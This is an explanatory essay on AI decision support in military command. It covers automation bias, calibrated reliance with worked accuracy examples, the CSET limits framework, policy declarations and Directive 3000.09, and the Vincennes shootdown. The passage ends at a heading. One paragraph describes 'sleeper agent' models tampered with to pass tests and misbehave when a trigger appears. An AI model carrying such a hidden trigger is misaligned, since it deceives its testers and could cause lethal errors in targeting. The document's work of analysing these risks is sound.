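# AI decision support in military command and control: why users must understand a system's limits before relying on it

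## Information superiority and the tools built to achieve it

Command and control is a commander's exercise of authority over forces, supported by the staff, procedures and systems that inform and carry out decisions. Armed forces have used computers for this for decades. Many now also use artificial intelligence (AI), often in decision support systems, which analyse data and offer assessments or options that a person may accept or reject. These systems may mark vehicles in drone video, flag a ship that has left its usual route, or rank targets for an artillery battery. The person reading the output seldom has time to redo the analysis, so it is important that they know when the output is likely to be wrong.

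### What a commander and staff do

The commander of any sizeable force works through a staff, whose sections gather reports about the enemy, track the force's own units, fuel and ammunition, prepare candidate plans (called courses of action) and turn the chosen one into orders. This work is usually described as a four-step cycle: observe, orient, decide, act. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot, proposed the cycle, which officers still call the OODA loop after its initials.

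When a brigade headquarters' drone films eleven lorries near a bridge, the staff is observing. Orientation is harder, because the staff has to work out whose lorries they are, whether they are arriving or leaving, and how they fit with a radio message intercepted the night before. The commander then decides, for example, to shell the bridge or to wait, and the staff sends the orders. The action changes the situation, the enemy responds, and the cycle begins again with fresh observations. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) points out that military thinkers have long tied advantage to going round this loop more skilfully and quickly than the opponent.

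A daunting amount of information goes into the loop. A senior commander needs to know the numbers, condition, location and supplies of friendly and enemy forces. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) adds geography, weather, time delays and the social and political setting to that list. Soldiers have long called this burden the fog of war because the information is incomplete, confusing and constantly changing.

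More sensors reduce some uncertainties but create others. The eleven lorries may turn up in the drone's video, on a ground radar and in an intercepted phone call, with different times and with positions a few hundred metres apart. Someone has to work out whether these are three reports of one column or reports of three columns. With ten sources, there are 45 pairs to compare; with a hundred, there are 4,950. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) warns that the growing supply of data "threatens to overwhelm" the American forces' technical means of collecting and aggregating it, so the problem affects machines as well as people. The strategy also says that events are outpacing existing organisations and decision processes.

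### From information superiority to decision advantage

The goal behind today's systems is older than the AI in them. *Joint Vision 2010*, published by the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1996, was a template for the American forces of the early twenty-first century. It argued that commanders had often needed to mass troops and weapons in one place, which took time and gave the enemy a large target. If commanders knew where everything was and had accurate long-range weapons, they could achieve the same effect with scattered units. This would change manoeuvre, strikes, protection and supply, and all four changes depended on what the Joint Chiefs called information superiority.

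The Joint Chiefs defined information superiority as "the capability to collect, process, and disseminate an uninterrupted flow of information" while exploiting an adversary's ability to do the same or denying it to him. The second half matters as much as the first because it makes superiority a contest, and the Joint Chiefs expected resourceful enemies to attack American information systems in return. But the definition concerns only the flow of information, so an army could meet it fully and still misinterpret what it saw.

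In *Enabling The Joint Vision*, a companion publication, the US Joint Staff explained that information superiority varies with the mission, the environment and what the force needs to know at the time.

*Network Centric Warfare* (Alberts, Garstka and Stein, 1999) gave the fullest theory of information superiority. It drew on the example of firms that had linked up their information, reorganised around it and come to dominate their markets. The book describes information as a box with three dimensions, relevance, accuracy and timeliness, each with a maximum of 100 per cent. Each side in a war has its own box. Offensive information operations are meant to shrink the opponent's box, and defensive ones are meant to keep one's own from shrinking. Superiority is the difference between the two boxes, so a force can gain it by degrading the enemy's information without improving its own understanding.

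Alberts and colleagues compared information superiority to air superiority, which commanders value for what it lets them do rather than for its own sake. They expected the gain to come from linking sensors, decision makers and weapons in a network so that everyone shared the same awareness of the situation. Units could then coordinate among themselves with less waiting for orders, which would speed up command. They cited scattered early evidence that this worked, but conceded that network-centric warfare was "far more a state of mind than a concrete reality".

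More information does not necessarily bring better understanding, as American military planners themselves acknowledged. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already granted that technology could reduce the fog and friction of war but never eliminate them. *Joint Vision 2020*, the successor document of 2000, states, "Decision superiority does not automatically result from information superiority." It uses "decision superiority" to mean better decisions, reached and carried out faster than an opponent can react, and says that achieving this also takes training, experience, suitable organisation and the right tools of command. It also warns that information systems bring friction and fog of their own. A feed might lag by ten minutes, for example, or a screen might hold so many symbols that nobody notices the important one.

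Critics of networking also feared that a force might move so fast that it ended up responding to its own moves instead of the enemy's. Alberts and colleagues answered that networks make speed possible but do not compel anyone to use it. Elsewhere in their book, however, they describe how the spread of real-time news and images cuts the time leaders have to decide. This makes their answer look weaker, since a commander under that pressure is not choosing speed freely.

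Official language has since shifted from information to decisions. The US Air Force's 2021 doctrine begins its definition of "decision advantage" with "situational understanding", which the 1990s definition left out. Price, who teaches at the Air Command and Staff College, quotes the 2021 definition and proposes changing it to account for initiative. In its 2022 strategy, the Department of Defense refers to "information and decision advantage" and reduces command to three functions: sense, make sense and act. The department wants AI to speed up the making-sense stage, when data becomes information and information becomes knowledge.

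The strategy expected AI tools to create a need for bundles of authority that superiors approve in advance and that particular events trigger. Superiors would then make part of the decision before anyone had seen the situation it applied to.

It is less clear whether all this can become working software. *Decision Superiority Through Joint All-Domain Command and Control*, an article on the Sixteenth Air Force's website, calls decision superiority the ultimate purpose of the effort. It also admits that the concept has "proved elusive", partly because it is hard to turn an aspiration into programming requirements.

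The debate about speed also continues. Murray and colleagues argue that a headquarters that decides quickly from a single snapshot may act on a situation that has already changed, while one that waits to keep up with events may miss its chance. Their argument is about cognitive warfare, the contest over what people believe and how they decide, and it is conceptual, without supporting measurements. The brigade and its lorries present the same dilemma, since they may have crossed the bridge by the time the guns are ready.

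### Awareness, planning and prediction

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision support systems back to the 1970s. Early systems relied on decision trees, branching chains of questions to which developers gradually added expert knowledge. Today developers more often train a model on large volumes of data, from which it extracts statistical patterns. In a large model, these patterns are spread over millions of numbers, so nobody can find the source of an error by reading through them, as a patient officer could with the old rules.

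Probasco and colleagues reviewed a range of such systems, largely American, and sorted the proposed uses into situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction. They relied largely on public statements by governments and vendors and did not know exactly how the systems worked, so their list reflects what militaries want as much as what they have. The categories are still useful because a system can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another.

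Awareness means knowing what is happening now, such as where friendly and enemy forces are, which ship is behaving oddly and what the local press is reporting. This information often goes onto a common operating picture, a display of friendly, enemy and civilian positions shared by several headquarters. Friends who share their phone locations have a small version of it. If one phone's battery dies, its dot may stay where it was and mislead the whole group. An error on a military picture likewise reaches every headquarters that uses it. Some displays let the user question what is on them, an approach known as visual analytics.

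Proposed AI planning tools range from resupply and mass-casualty care to matching weapons with targets and drafting courses of action. The Swedish Defence University's *How AI can improve military decision support* (2025) describes two models that Peter Bovet Emanuel, a lieutenant colonel, built and tested for his doctorate. The first, a neural network trained on satellite imagery, also accounts for how terrain affects radio signals. It identifies likely positions for an enemy radar so that staff can point their sensors there first. The second, a more traditional optimisation program, selects targets when there are many candidates and few means of attacking them. The user can adjust it to the commander's priorities, so the list of targets may change even when nothing on the ground has changed.

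Prediction covers questions as varied as when an engine will need a new part, whether a plan will succeed, and whether a country is heading for an uprising. Probasco and colleagues recall King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to march against the Persians and learned that he would destroy a great empire. He marched, and the empire he destroyed was his own. They advise users to pay attention to how a prediction is worded. A screen that reads "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" presents the data as a prophecy. It could instead report that in 90% of past cases with these indicators, unrest followed within so many weeks, which would let the reader ask how many cases there were and in which countries.

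They also recommend extra scrutiny for any prediction that does not rest on well-understood physical laws and directly relevant data. This would include predicting a revolt, but not the impact point of a ballistic missile. Alberts and colleagues, though enthusiastic about networks, thought in 1999 that predicting the behaviour of people and organisations would remain well beyond the state of the art.

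A few techniques do most of the work across the three tasks:

- Data fusion combines reports from several sources into one estimate of what is where. It is how three sightings of the lorries become one column on the map.
- Computer vision labels objects in images and video, such as a tank or a building, after training on many examples.
- Anomaly detection compares new data with a pattern of normal behaviour and flags whatever departs from it. Whether the departure is hostile or merely unusual is a separate question.
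- Large language models are models trained on text that produce fluent answers, which may be false. Vendors offer them for summaries, briefings and draft plans.

Commercial products tend to combine these tasks, which blurs the lines between them. One example Wood and colleagues give is MetaConstellation, a platform from the American software company Palantir. Its vision models search satellite and other imagery for objects, and its language-processing models go through text. Users can type questions in plain English or set rules that trigger alerts. The Maven Smart System, which the US military uses, also combines several of these tasks. Much of the public description of MetaConstellation comes from Palantir, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without checking it.

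### Relying on advice too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automation, and it takes two forms. In the first, a person follows wrong advice, as when a driver obeys the satnav and turns past a warning sign onto a flooded road. In the second, a person misses something the system did not flag, as when someone sends a letter with "form" in place of "from" because the spellchecker did not underline it. In a headquarters, staff might make the first error by shelling lorries that the software has wrongly labelled as military, and the second by overlooking a column that it has not marked. The second error is harder to guard against because there is no alert to question.

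Probasco and colleagues write that untrained users tend to assume the system knows best, even when their own judgement disagrees. They think the danger is greatest when the task is to integrate large amounts of data, because people believe computers are better at it. This is a problem because armed forces want the software for exactly that task.

The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right. For example, a man might delete his weather app after one rained-out picnic and judge the weather by looking at the sky, even though the app had been more accurate. A military staff may likewise dismiss a valid warning after repeated false alarms.

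Calibrated reliance means following a system's advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. A driver does this when she follows her satnav across an unfamiliar city but ignores it at a junction that has been under reconstruction since the map came out. Calibration depends on judging when the advice is likely to be right, so it differs from a moderate level of trust somewhere between gullibility and stubbornness, as simple arithmetic shows.

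Suppose a system sorts a hundred vessels into fishing boats and warships and gets ninety right. An officer who accepts every answer makes ten errors. A second officer, who distrusts the system, overrules thirty answers at random. On average he corrects three mistakes and spoils twenty-seven correct answers, which leaves him with thirty-four errors. A third officer knows that the system does badly on vessels filmed through fog. She overrules only the twelve answers that came from foggy images, eight of which were wrong. She spoils four correct answers and misses two mistakes, so she ends up with six errors.

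She trusted the system less than the first officer did and more than the second did, but knowing one of its limits is what helped her. If she had raised a dozen objections at random, she would have been worse off than if she had raised none. A system's limits are the conditions, data gaps and kinds of question for which its output becomes unreliable.

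## The case for knowing a system's limits before relying on it

If the officer who overruled the software on foggy images had known only that it was right nine times in ten, she could not have told which twelve answers needed checking.

Armed forces put a person between the software's output and the action so that someone can catch mistakes. If that person has no time to redo the analysis, she needs some other way to tell which answers are likely to be wrong. An average accuracy figure does not help with this because it is the same for every answer. She therefore adds safety only if she knows the conditions in which the system tends to fail and can recognise them when they arise.

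Users do not need to know a system's limits when they can easily check its output for themselves. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine security staff whose software flags an unarmed person as a threat. Someone looks at the video, sees no weapon and takes no action. That person does not need to know what the software is bad at, because the footage shows whether the flagged person is armed. Much military decision support cannot be checked this way. A ranked target list may combine intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, warn that people under time pressure will struggle to verify such recommendations independently. The argument for knowing a system's limits applies to cases like these.

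### A worked example

An invented example shows how much this knowledge can help. A classifier labels vehicles in drone images as military or civilian. It is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 40% of the time in snow, while an analyst who looks at the same images is right 80% of the time in both conditions. It snows on 20% of days, and the drone sends the same number of images every day.

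| Policy | Clear days | Snowy days | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust the machine | 95% | 40% | 84% |
| Never trust the machine | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Machine in clear weather, analyst in snow | 95% | 80% | 92% |

The machine's overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% plus 0.2 × 40%, or 84%, which is higher than the analyst's. A headquarters that knew only their overall accuracy would reasonably accept all the machine's answers and get 160 images wrong in every thousand. If the analyst takes over whenever it snows, the number of errors falls to 80, even though she is less accurate on average.

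Suppose instead that she checks every image but knows nothing about the snow problem. If her mistakes and the machine's are unrelated, they will disagree on about 296 images in a thousand, and the machine will be right on 168 of those. Her best policy is then to accept the machine's answer every time, which leaves accuracy at 84%, the same as if the machine worked alone. On snowy days, she is right in 96 of the 112 disagreements, but she can't make use of this unless she knows about it.

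She also has to know how accurate her own judgment is. If snow reduced her accuracy as much as it reduces the machine's, she should distrust both and wait for the weather to clear, or send a different sensor.

The machine's 84% accuracy also depends on how often it snows. If more than about 27% of images are snowy, an analyst who always trusts the machine does worse than one who never trusts it. An enemy who learned of the weakness might move mainly in snow. If 60% of the images then came from snowy days, the machine's accuracy would fall to 62%, while the analyst who switches by weather would still get 86% right.

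### Models that nobody can see inside

One objection is that nobody really understands these models, so a rule requiring users to understand them would forbid their use. Wood and Rebera distinguish two kinds of opacity. A system is opaque in practice when a person could understand it in theory but lacks the training or time, perhaps because it has too many connections to go through or because a new version replaces it within weeks. It is opaque in principle when nobody, including the developer, can understand it. Wood and Rebera think virtually all models trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

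But the analyst in the example gains her eight percentage points without knowing why snow confuses the classifier. She needs to know only two error rates and the weather. To give users this sort of knowledge, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, call for careful tests under different operating conditions, with the results passed on to users. Wood and Rebera likewise argue that people can use opaque systems responsibly if they have good judgement and "minimal sufficient knowledge" of what the systems do.

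This reply holds only if the system has been tested adequately in the relevant conditions. Testers have to think of testing in snow, and Wood and Rebera themselves warn that users of an opaque autonomous weapon may not know which mistakes it could make, and so cannot set sensible restrictions on it. Testers also need enough snowy images. If they had only five and the machine labelled two correctly, its score would be 40%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%, so the analyst could not tell from the score whether to overrule it.

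Sabotage is even harder to detect. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe "sleeper agents", models that someone has tampered with so that they behave normally in testing but go wrong when a particular trigger appears. A table of error rates would not reveal the tampering. Researchers have produced this behaviour in experiments, though the memo does not report a case from a fielded military system. More generally, an earlier paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, *Summary of "Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage"*, acknowledges that nobody can guarantee that a probabilistic system will behave exactly as intended. It recommends involving senior decision-makers in testing the systems they will rely on.

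Some official texts also set a standard that error rates cannot meet. REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit in Seoul, says that relevant personnel should be able to "adequately understand, explain, trace and trust" a system's outputs. The analyst can decide sensibly when to trust the classifier, but she cannot trace how it reached a label. If armed forces took "trace" literally, they would have to give up most large models. It is more realistic to require error rates for each condition, provided users also learn which conditions, such as snow, nobody has tested.

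### The CSET framework

The April 2025 CSET report by Probasco, Toner and colleagues gives commanders a list of areas to check for problems, which they first set out in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*. They group ten concerns under scope, data and human-machine interaction.

**Scope** covers what a system is for and where it works. The most familiar problem is context shift, a difference between the conditions of use and those of training or testing. Models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic changed people's habits. Probasco and colleagues also give a hypothetical example that is closer to what a military user would face. A model that learned to find flooded buildings from overhead images of Houston might do badly in Orenburg in Russia or Liers in Germany, where the landscape looks different. Operators can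 sometimes easily see that performance has dropped, but not always, since the model's map of Orenburg might look as tidy as its map of Houston while being less accurate.

Probasco and colleagues recommend extra scrutiny for predictions about people, which is also a question of scope. Weather forecasters have long records, plenty of instruments and a reasonable grasp of the physics, yet they can forecast reliably only about a week ahead. Someone forecasting an uprising has much less evidence to work from. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that, apart from physics-based models, few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated. Staffs use the unvalidated ones anyway. The paper accepts that these models can help to structure a decision or challenge an assumption, which is a more modest use than predicting the outcome.

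A system may also lack a clear purpose or drift from its original one. A language model that summarises reports might suit a trained intelligence officer, who would notice if it left out an important indicator, but a senior commander without that background could miss the omission. Probasco and colleagues are particularly worried by demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, looks up facts, drafts courses of action and sends commands to a drone. When users can ask for anything in ordinary language, they can't tell which kinds of request have been well tested.

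Finally, no system, however good, can remove all uncertainty. Knowing from a thousand tosses that a coin is fair does not help anyone call the next one. An enemy commander's choice between two roads is at least as hard to predict, and he may be trying to surprise his opponent. Probasco and colleagues quote a Russian statement about the prospect of AI "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment". They think this is impossible in most real settings, so commanders will still have to use their judgement.

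**Data** matters because a system may not have learned from anything that supports its conclusions. Quality is one concern, since some things can't be measured directly. Meteorologists can measure the temperature and pressure of the atmosphere they want to forecast, but analysts can only infer opinions from what people say or do. Developers sometimes fill gaps with simulated data. This can work for missiles, tanks and ships, because engineers understand the mechanics and can test the simulation against reality. It is much less promising for social and political questions, where nobody has a reliable account of cause and effect.

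The data may also be skewed. A unit with a poor radio link sends few reports, while one busy sensor floods the system with data about its own small area, so the map seems to show everything happening near that sensor. Enemies distort the data further by hiding and planting false information. Social media posts come from an unrepresentative set of people, who may not do what they say online, so the authors advise scepticism about any system that predicts violence mainly from such posts.

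Another problem is a scarcity of relevant examples, which a larger dataset of the wrong kind will not solve. There may be billions of posts and news reports to analyse, but at most a few hundred uprisings from which to learn what precedes one. Armed forces also hide their rarest and most valuable weapons, so there may be hardly any examples of what an opponent most wants to detect. Probasco and colleagues think traditional intelligence analysis is more valuable in such cases because analysts can draw on a rich understanding of a particular country or army. Scarcity also limits what users can know about the system's errors, as with the five snowy images.

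In human-machine interaction, the person and the software form one system with its own strengths and weaknesses. Probasco and colleagues warn against false expectations of large language models, which can invent both facts and reasons for a recommendation. Users also bring biases. An officer who already expects an attack from the north may accept a weak alert about the north and ignore a strong one about the east. The software can reinforce this confirmation bias even when each alert is accurate. Stress makes the bias worse or at least different. The US Navy ran a research project on decision-making under stress because people handling large amounts of data reason differently than they do in calm conditions. Probasco and colleagues allow that software might also help people decide better under stress.

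Organisations can misjudge a system too. A headquarters that buys software to save time may cut the staff who used to check the results and then expect more decisions from those who remain. Probasco and colleagues contrast this with how the US Navy handles its Close-In Weapon System, a shipboard gun that can fire autonomously. Crews switch on the autonomous setting only under strict conditions and by a well-known procedure.

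The framework is a set of questions, with no scoring system and no threshold for how many bad answers should rule a system out. The paper does not test whether commanders who use the framework make fewer mistakes. The framework's main value is in turning a vague instruction to "understand the limits" into questions that a staff can ask the developer.

### Qualified people and certified units

The report's five recommendations all concern people and organisations. Probasco and colleagues expect engineers to improve the technology, but they assume that human governance will remain necessary and that people are the last line of defence.

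They begin with deployment criteria. A commander should decide when, where and for what purpose the staff may use a system, and should be ready to withdraw that permission as conditions change. In the invented example, the commander could issue a standing order to rely on the classifier's labels only in clear weather, so that the staff would not depend on one analyst to remember the problem with snow.

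The second recommendation is to train and qualify operators through classroom teaching and practical experience. For systems involved in lethal decisions, operators would take a demanding examination, after which their unit's commander would grant an official qualification suited to their role. The paper gives an early example, a responsible-AI training programme at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government.

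A qualified operator also needs a unit that can use the system properly, so Probasco and colleagues want leaders to certify whole units as well, repeatedly and if possible continuously. Units would log how they used the system and how well it worked, and share the results with data scientists, testing experts and operations analysts. Repetition is important because knowledge of a system's limits can go out of date. Suppose the developer retrains the classifier and its accuracy in snow rises from 40% to 85%. An analyst who is 80% accurate in snow was right to overrule the old version on snowy days, but she would make results worse if she kept doing so after the retraining.

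The remaining recommendations are about sharing what people learn. Each unit would have a Responsible AI officer, similar to the safety officers many units already have, to advise operators and pass on new information. The officer would also record errors and harms for a central collection that other operators and researchers could search. The authors want the armed forces to publish at least some of these reports, since another country's forces might otherwise repeat the same mistake. When they wrote, the Department of Defense was still developing its own procedure for recording AI incidents.

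All this would take time and staff, and Probasco and colleagues don't estimate how many errors it would prevent. They argue largely by comparison with existing military safety programmes. The comparison is reasonable, but a wrong label on a screen may look exactly like a right one, which makes it harder to recognise than an unsafe ladder.

### What governments have promised

Many governments have already accepted that people should understand the limits of the military AI they use. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023. Under provision G, states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, so that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". The training should enable them to make judgements that fit the context and reduce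 the risk of automation bias.

Provision H calls for explicit, well-defined uses, and provision I calls for rigorous testing within those uses. Both support provision G, because testers can measure how often a system fails only after its use is defined.

Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in their commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, that the declaration of the same name covers decision support systems as well as weapons. Steene, a Pentagon official, had helped to develop the declaration. Both authors read provision G as applying to commanders as well as operators. They also say that understanding a system will itself make people less prone to automation bias, but this claim about human behaviour needs experimental evidence.

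Thirty-two states had endorsed the Declaration by 1 November 2023, and the 315th Airlift Wing, a US Air Force Reserve unit, later put the number at 47. The Declaration is not legally binding. It also does not specify how much understanding is sufficient, so a state could run a one-hour briefing and claim to have complied.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, contains a similar condition. It is a draft by a United Nations group of government experts working on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Under the draft, states should ensure that people understand the capabilities and limitations of these weapons, through realistic testing and through training for operators and those in the chain of command. States should also take steps against automation bias and provide understandable interfaces. The experts had reached only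 provisional consensus, and no part of the text was final until the whole text was.

The draft applies to weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator stepping in. The same software would fall outside that definition if it identified the target and then waited for an officer to press a button. The officer might know no more about the software's weaknesses than the operator of the autonomous weapon does.

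REAIM, a series of international meetings on responsible military AI, addressed this case more directly in its 2026 *Pathways to Action*. *Pathways to Action* states that AI-enabled decision support should support human judgement, not replace it. It also calls for structured training and familiarisation before operational use, so that operators and those in the chain of command understand what a system can and cannot do. However, it only invites states and others to take these steps.

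### The gap in Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. It requires reviews to ensure that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Steene and Jenks note that, with some exceptions, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it is fielded.

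Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive leaves out decision support, because a program that analyses intelligence, suggests targets or ranks courses of action does not fire anything. They attribute the lack of attention to a presumption that such programs leave human judgement intact because a person still gives the order. They think this is wrong, since the software has shaped the decision before that person sees it. An officer who chooses carefully among five targets may never learn that the software discarded a sixth, or why.

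They propose extending the directive to cover these systems. A named person would be accountable for each engagement that involved AI-generated targets or recommendations for lethal force. Operators would review every such target at each stage. The systems would keep readable records of their reasoning, and lawyers would review the systems as a means or method of warfare. Separately, they want operators, commanders and technical staff to learn how the systems fail.

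Some rules already cover decision support. The law of war applies to a strike however the staff chose the target, and Probasco and colleagues mention lengthy Pentagon guidance on responsible AI. But Directive 3000.09 does not subject decision support to the compulsory senior review it requires for autonomous weapons. This difference is hard to defend on grounds of risk alone, because a faulty target list could lead to many more deaths than a faulty autonomous gun on a single ship.

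The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the Secretary of Defense, 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required him to review it every year after that. The order refers broadly to "AI systems" that respect the chain of command, so the update could cover decision support, though the order does not specifically require it. As of early October, there was no public report that the department had issued the update.

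The introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. The people who want a faster system would then also decide whether its users understand it well enough.

The armed forces revised their targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes the unpublished text. The doctrine warns forces to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It also anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines without supplying any. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop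 for critical operational decisions. That assurance concerns a person's presence, which can add little, as the worked example showed.

### Orders and tempo

According to the new doctrine, AI will also shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, and speed up operations. This leads to a more serious objection than opacity. An analyst may know exactly when her system fails and still be unable to act on that knowledge, because she has too little time or has orders to keep producing targets.

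In the invented example, suppose the drone sends 200 images on a snowy day and the analyst needs five minutes to study each one. She can study 96 in an eight-hour shift. If her orders are to label all 200, she has to accept the machine's answer for the other 104. She will get about 77 of her own images right and the machine will get about 42 of the rest right, for an overall accuracy of 59%. With enough time to study every image, she would have reached 80%. More training on the classifier would not help her, because she already knows how snow affects it and lacks only the time to check its answers.

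Wood and Rebera acknowledge that a person in the loop may be too slow to intervene, unable to follow every step, or subject to automation bias. They suggest treating judgement as a resource that can run out. This fits the analyst well, although she would still have too little of it even if she never got tired. Probasco and colleagues argue that the number and speed of an organisation's decisions should depend on the risks and the quality of its process, and that commanders should not assume new software lets them do more with fewer people.

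The objection is right that individual knowledge is not enough, but it is still necessary. Someone has to know that the classifier is less accurate in snow before anyone can hire a second analyst, let the current analyst leave images unlabelled, or suspend the classifier until the weather improves. The analyst usually cannot order these measures, but her commander can. This is a good reason for provision G to include the people who approve a system's use, and for the commander to be responsible for the deployment criteria in the CSET report. A commander who sets a quota of 200 images a day needs to know the classifier's accuracy in snow at least as much as the analyst does.

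## Aegis in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

In 1988 and 2003, American crews who had minutes or less to judge an automated system's output shot down aircraft that were no threat. The cruiser USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner, although the ship's computers had recorded its altitude and transponder code correctly. Patriot missile batteries destroyed a British and an American jet after their computers wrongly reported incoming missiles. Both systems were an older kind of automation that followed rules engineers had written in advance, so nobody can estimate from these accidents how often today's trained models go wrong.

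### Seven minutes near the Strait of Hormuz

Aegis, the Vincennes's combat system, links a long-range radar to crew displays and to computers that track many ships and aircraft at once. The official account of the shootdown is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), by a team under Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded the radar track, the transponder replies and the buttons most operators pressed. The tapes did not cover the consoles of the captain and his two senior advisers, so nobody can establish which figures those three called up.

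On the morning of 3 July 1988 the Vincennes and a frigate were fighting Iranian gunboats. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus with some 290 people on board, took off for Dubai 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas. Military aircraft also used that airport, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The airliner climbed along a recognised air route that led towards the ships.

| Time (GMT) | Nautical miles from ship | Altitude on the tapes | On board the Vincennes |
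|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Just after take-off | Radar detects the aircraft; an operator enters it as "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | The identification supervisor reports a military transponder code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft | The ship tells the regional commander it will fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 ft | The captain holds fire |
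| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 ft | Reports of falling altitude reach the captain soon afterwards |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 ft | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54 | 8 | 13,500 ft | The missile hits |

Captain Will Rogers learned that the aircraft might be a threat about three minutes and forty seconds before he decided to fire, and most of his attention was on the gunboats. A round had jammed in one gun, and the ship was turning hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun on its targets. The turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information centre. Rogers had meant to fire at 20 miles, but he waited because the ship's electronic sensors had not confirmed that the aircraft was a fighter.

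### What the tapes held and what the crew reported

The tapes show the airliner climbing steadily from take-off until the missile hit it, but several people in the room remembered it descending. Captain Rogers had correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, then began calling out that it was coming down, and within about half a minute Rogers decided to fire. The ship's report after the action put the aircraft at 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots, but the tapes show it at 12,950 feet and 385 knots at launch.

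Fogarty's team never fully explained the difference. The coordinator may have called out decreasing distances that his listeners took for altitudes, since a count down from fifteen could mean miles or thousands of feet. Or he may have swapped the two figures when he read his console. One man remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched the aircraft's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist who advised the investigators suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is already sure what is happening unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit that belief.

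Stress may not be the whole explanation. A June 1992 thesis, hosted by the document archive The Black Vault, proposed organisational and contextual factors instead, and Fogarty's findings give that view some support. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him to advise on the whole force. The officer who took over the ship's own air-defence post had not finished qualifying for it, and the coordinator, who thought him weak, stepped in. The adviser beside Rogers then passed on the reports of a descent without checking them on the console in front of him, where a glance would have shown the altitude rising.

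The transponder error has a more mechanical explanation. A warship can send a radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Airliners answer in Mode III, which military aircraft can use too, while Mode II is military. The tapes show that Flight 655 answered only in Mode III, with the code 6760, but the identification supervisor saw a Mode II code, 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s.

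His indicator displayed replies from the distance he had set. He set it to Bandar Abbas as the airliner took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. The symbol he had selected moved with the airliner, but the distance setting did not change. Radio signals carried unusually far over the sea that day, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have supplied the reply. Fogarty's team could not prove that it did, though they found no sign that the airliner had sent the code.

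The coordinator queried the airliner again after the F-14 report and got only Mode III. This second reading was right, but the crew still believed the first. Someone who knew that the indicator kept receiving signals from the airport would have had a good reason to trust the second reading over the first.

The display made things worse. The senior officers sat before four large screens, each about a metre across, which showed every track's position, course and speed but not its changing altitude. To see that, an officer had to look at a small text read-out on a console, and Rogers habitually left the read-outs to operators he thought were better trained to use them. Operators could also type a short label next to any symbol on the large screens, and one of them labelled the airliner an F-14. The large screens therefore showed the officers the crew's mistaken identification but not the changing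 altitude that might have made them doubt it.

The same screens showed the airway as a single line, although it was 20 miles wide. Flight 655 was a little over three miles from the centreline, well inside the airway. Rogers had seen other airliners keep close to the centreline and took this distance as a sign that Flight 655 was different.

The change in the airliner's track number was a hazard and may have added to the confusion, but there is little evidence that it caused the false reports. The Vincennes first reported the airliner over its data link as track 4474, and the number soon changed to 4131. At 06:52 an operator called up 4474 again for five seconds and got a different aircraft, 110 miles away at 11,900 feet, flying at 448 knots. That speed is close to the 445 knots the crew later reported for the airliner, so someone could conceivably have mixed up the two. The investigators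 did not draw that conclusion, and they ruled out a fault in which the data link assigns one number to two aircraft at once.

### The claim that Aegis identified an airliner

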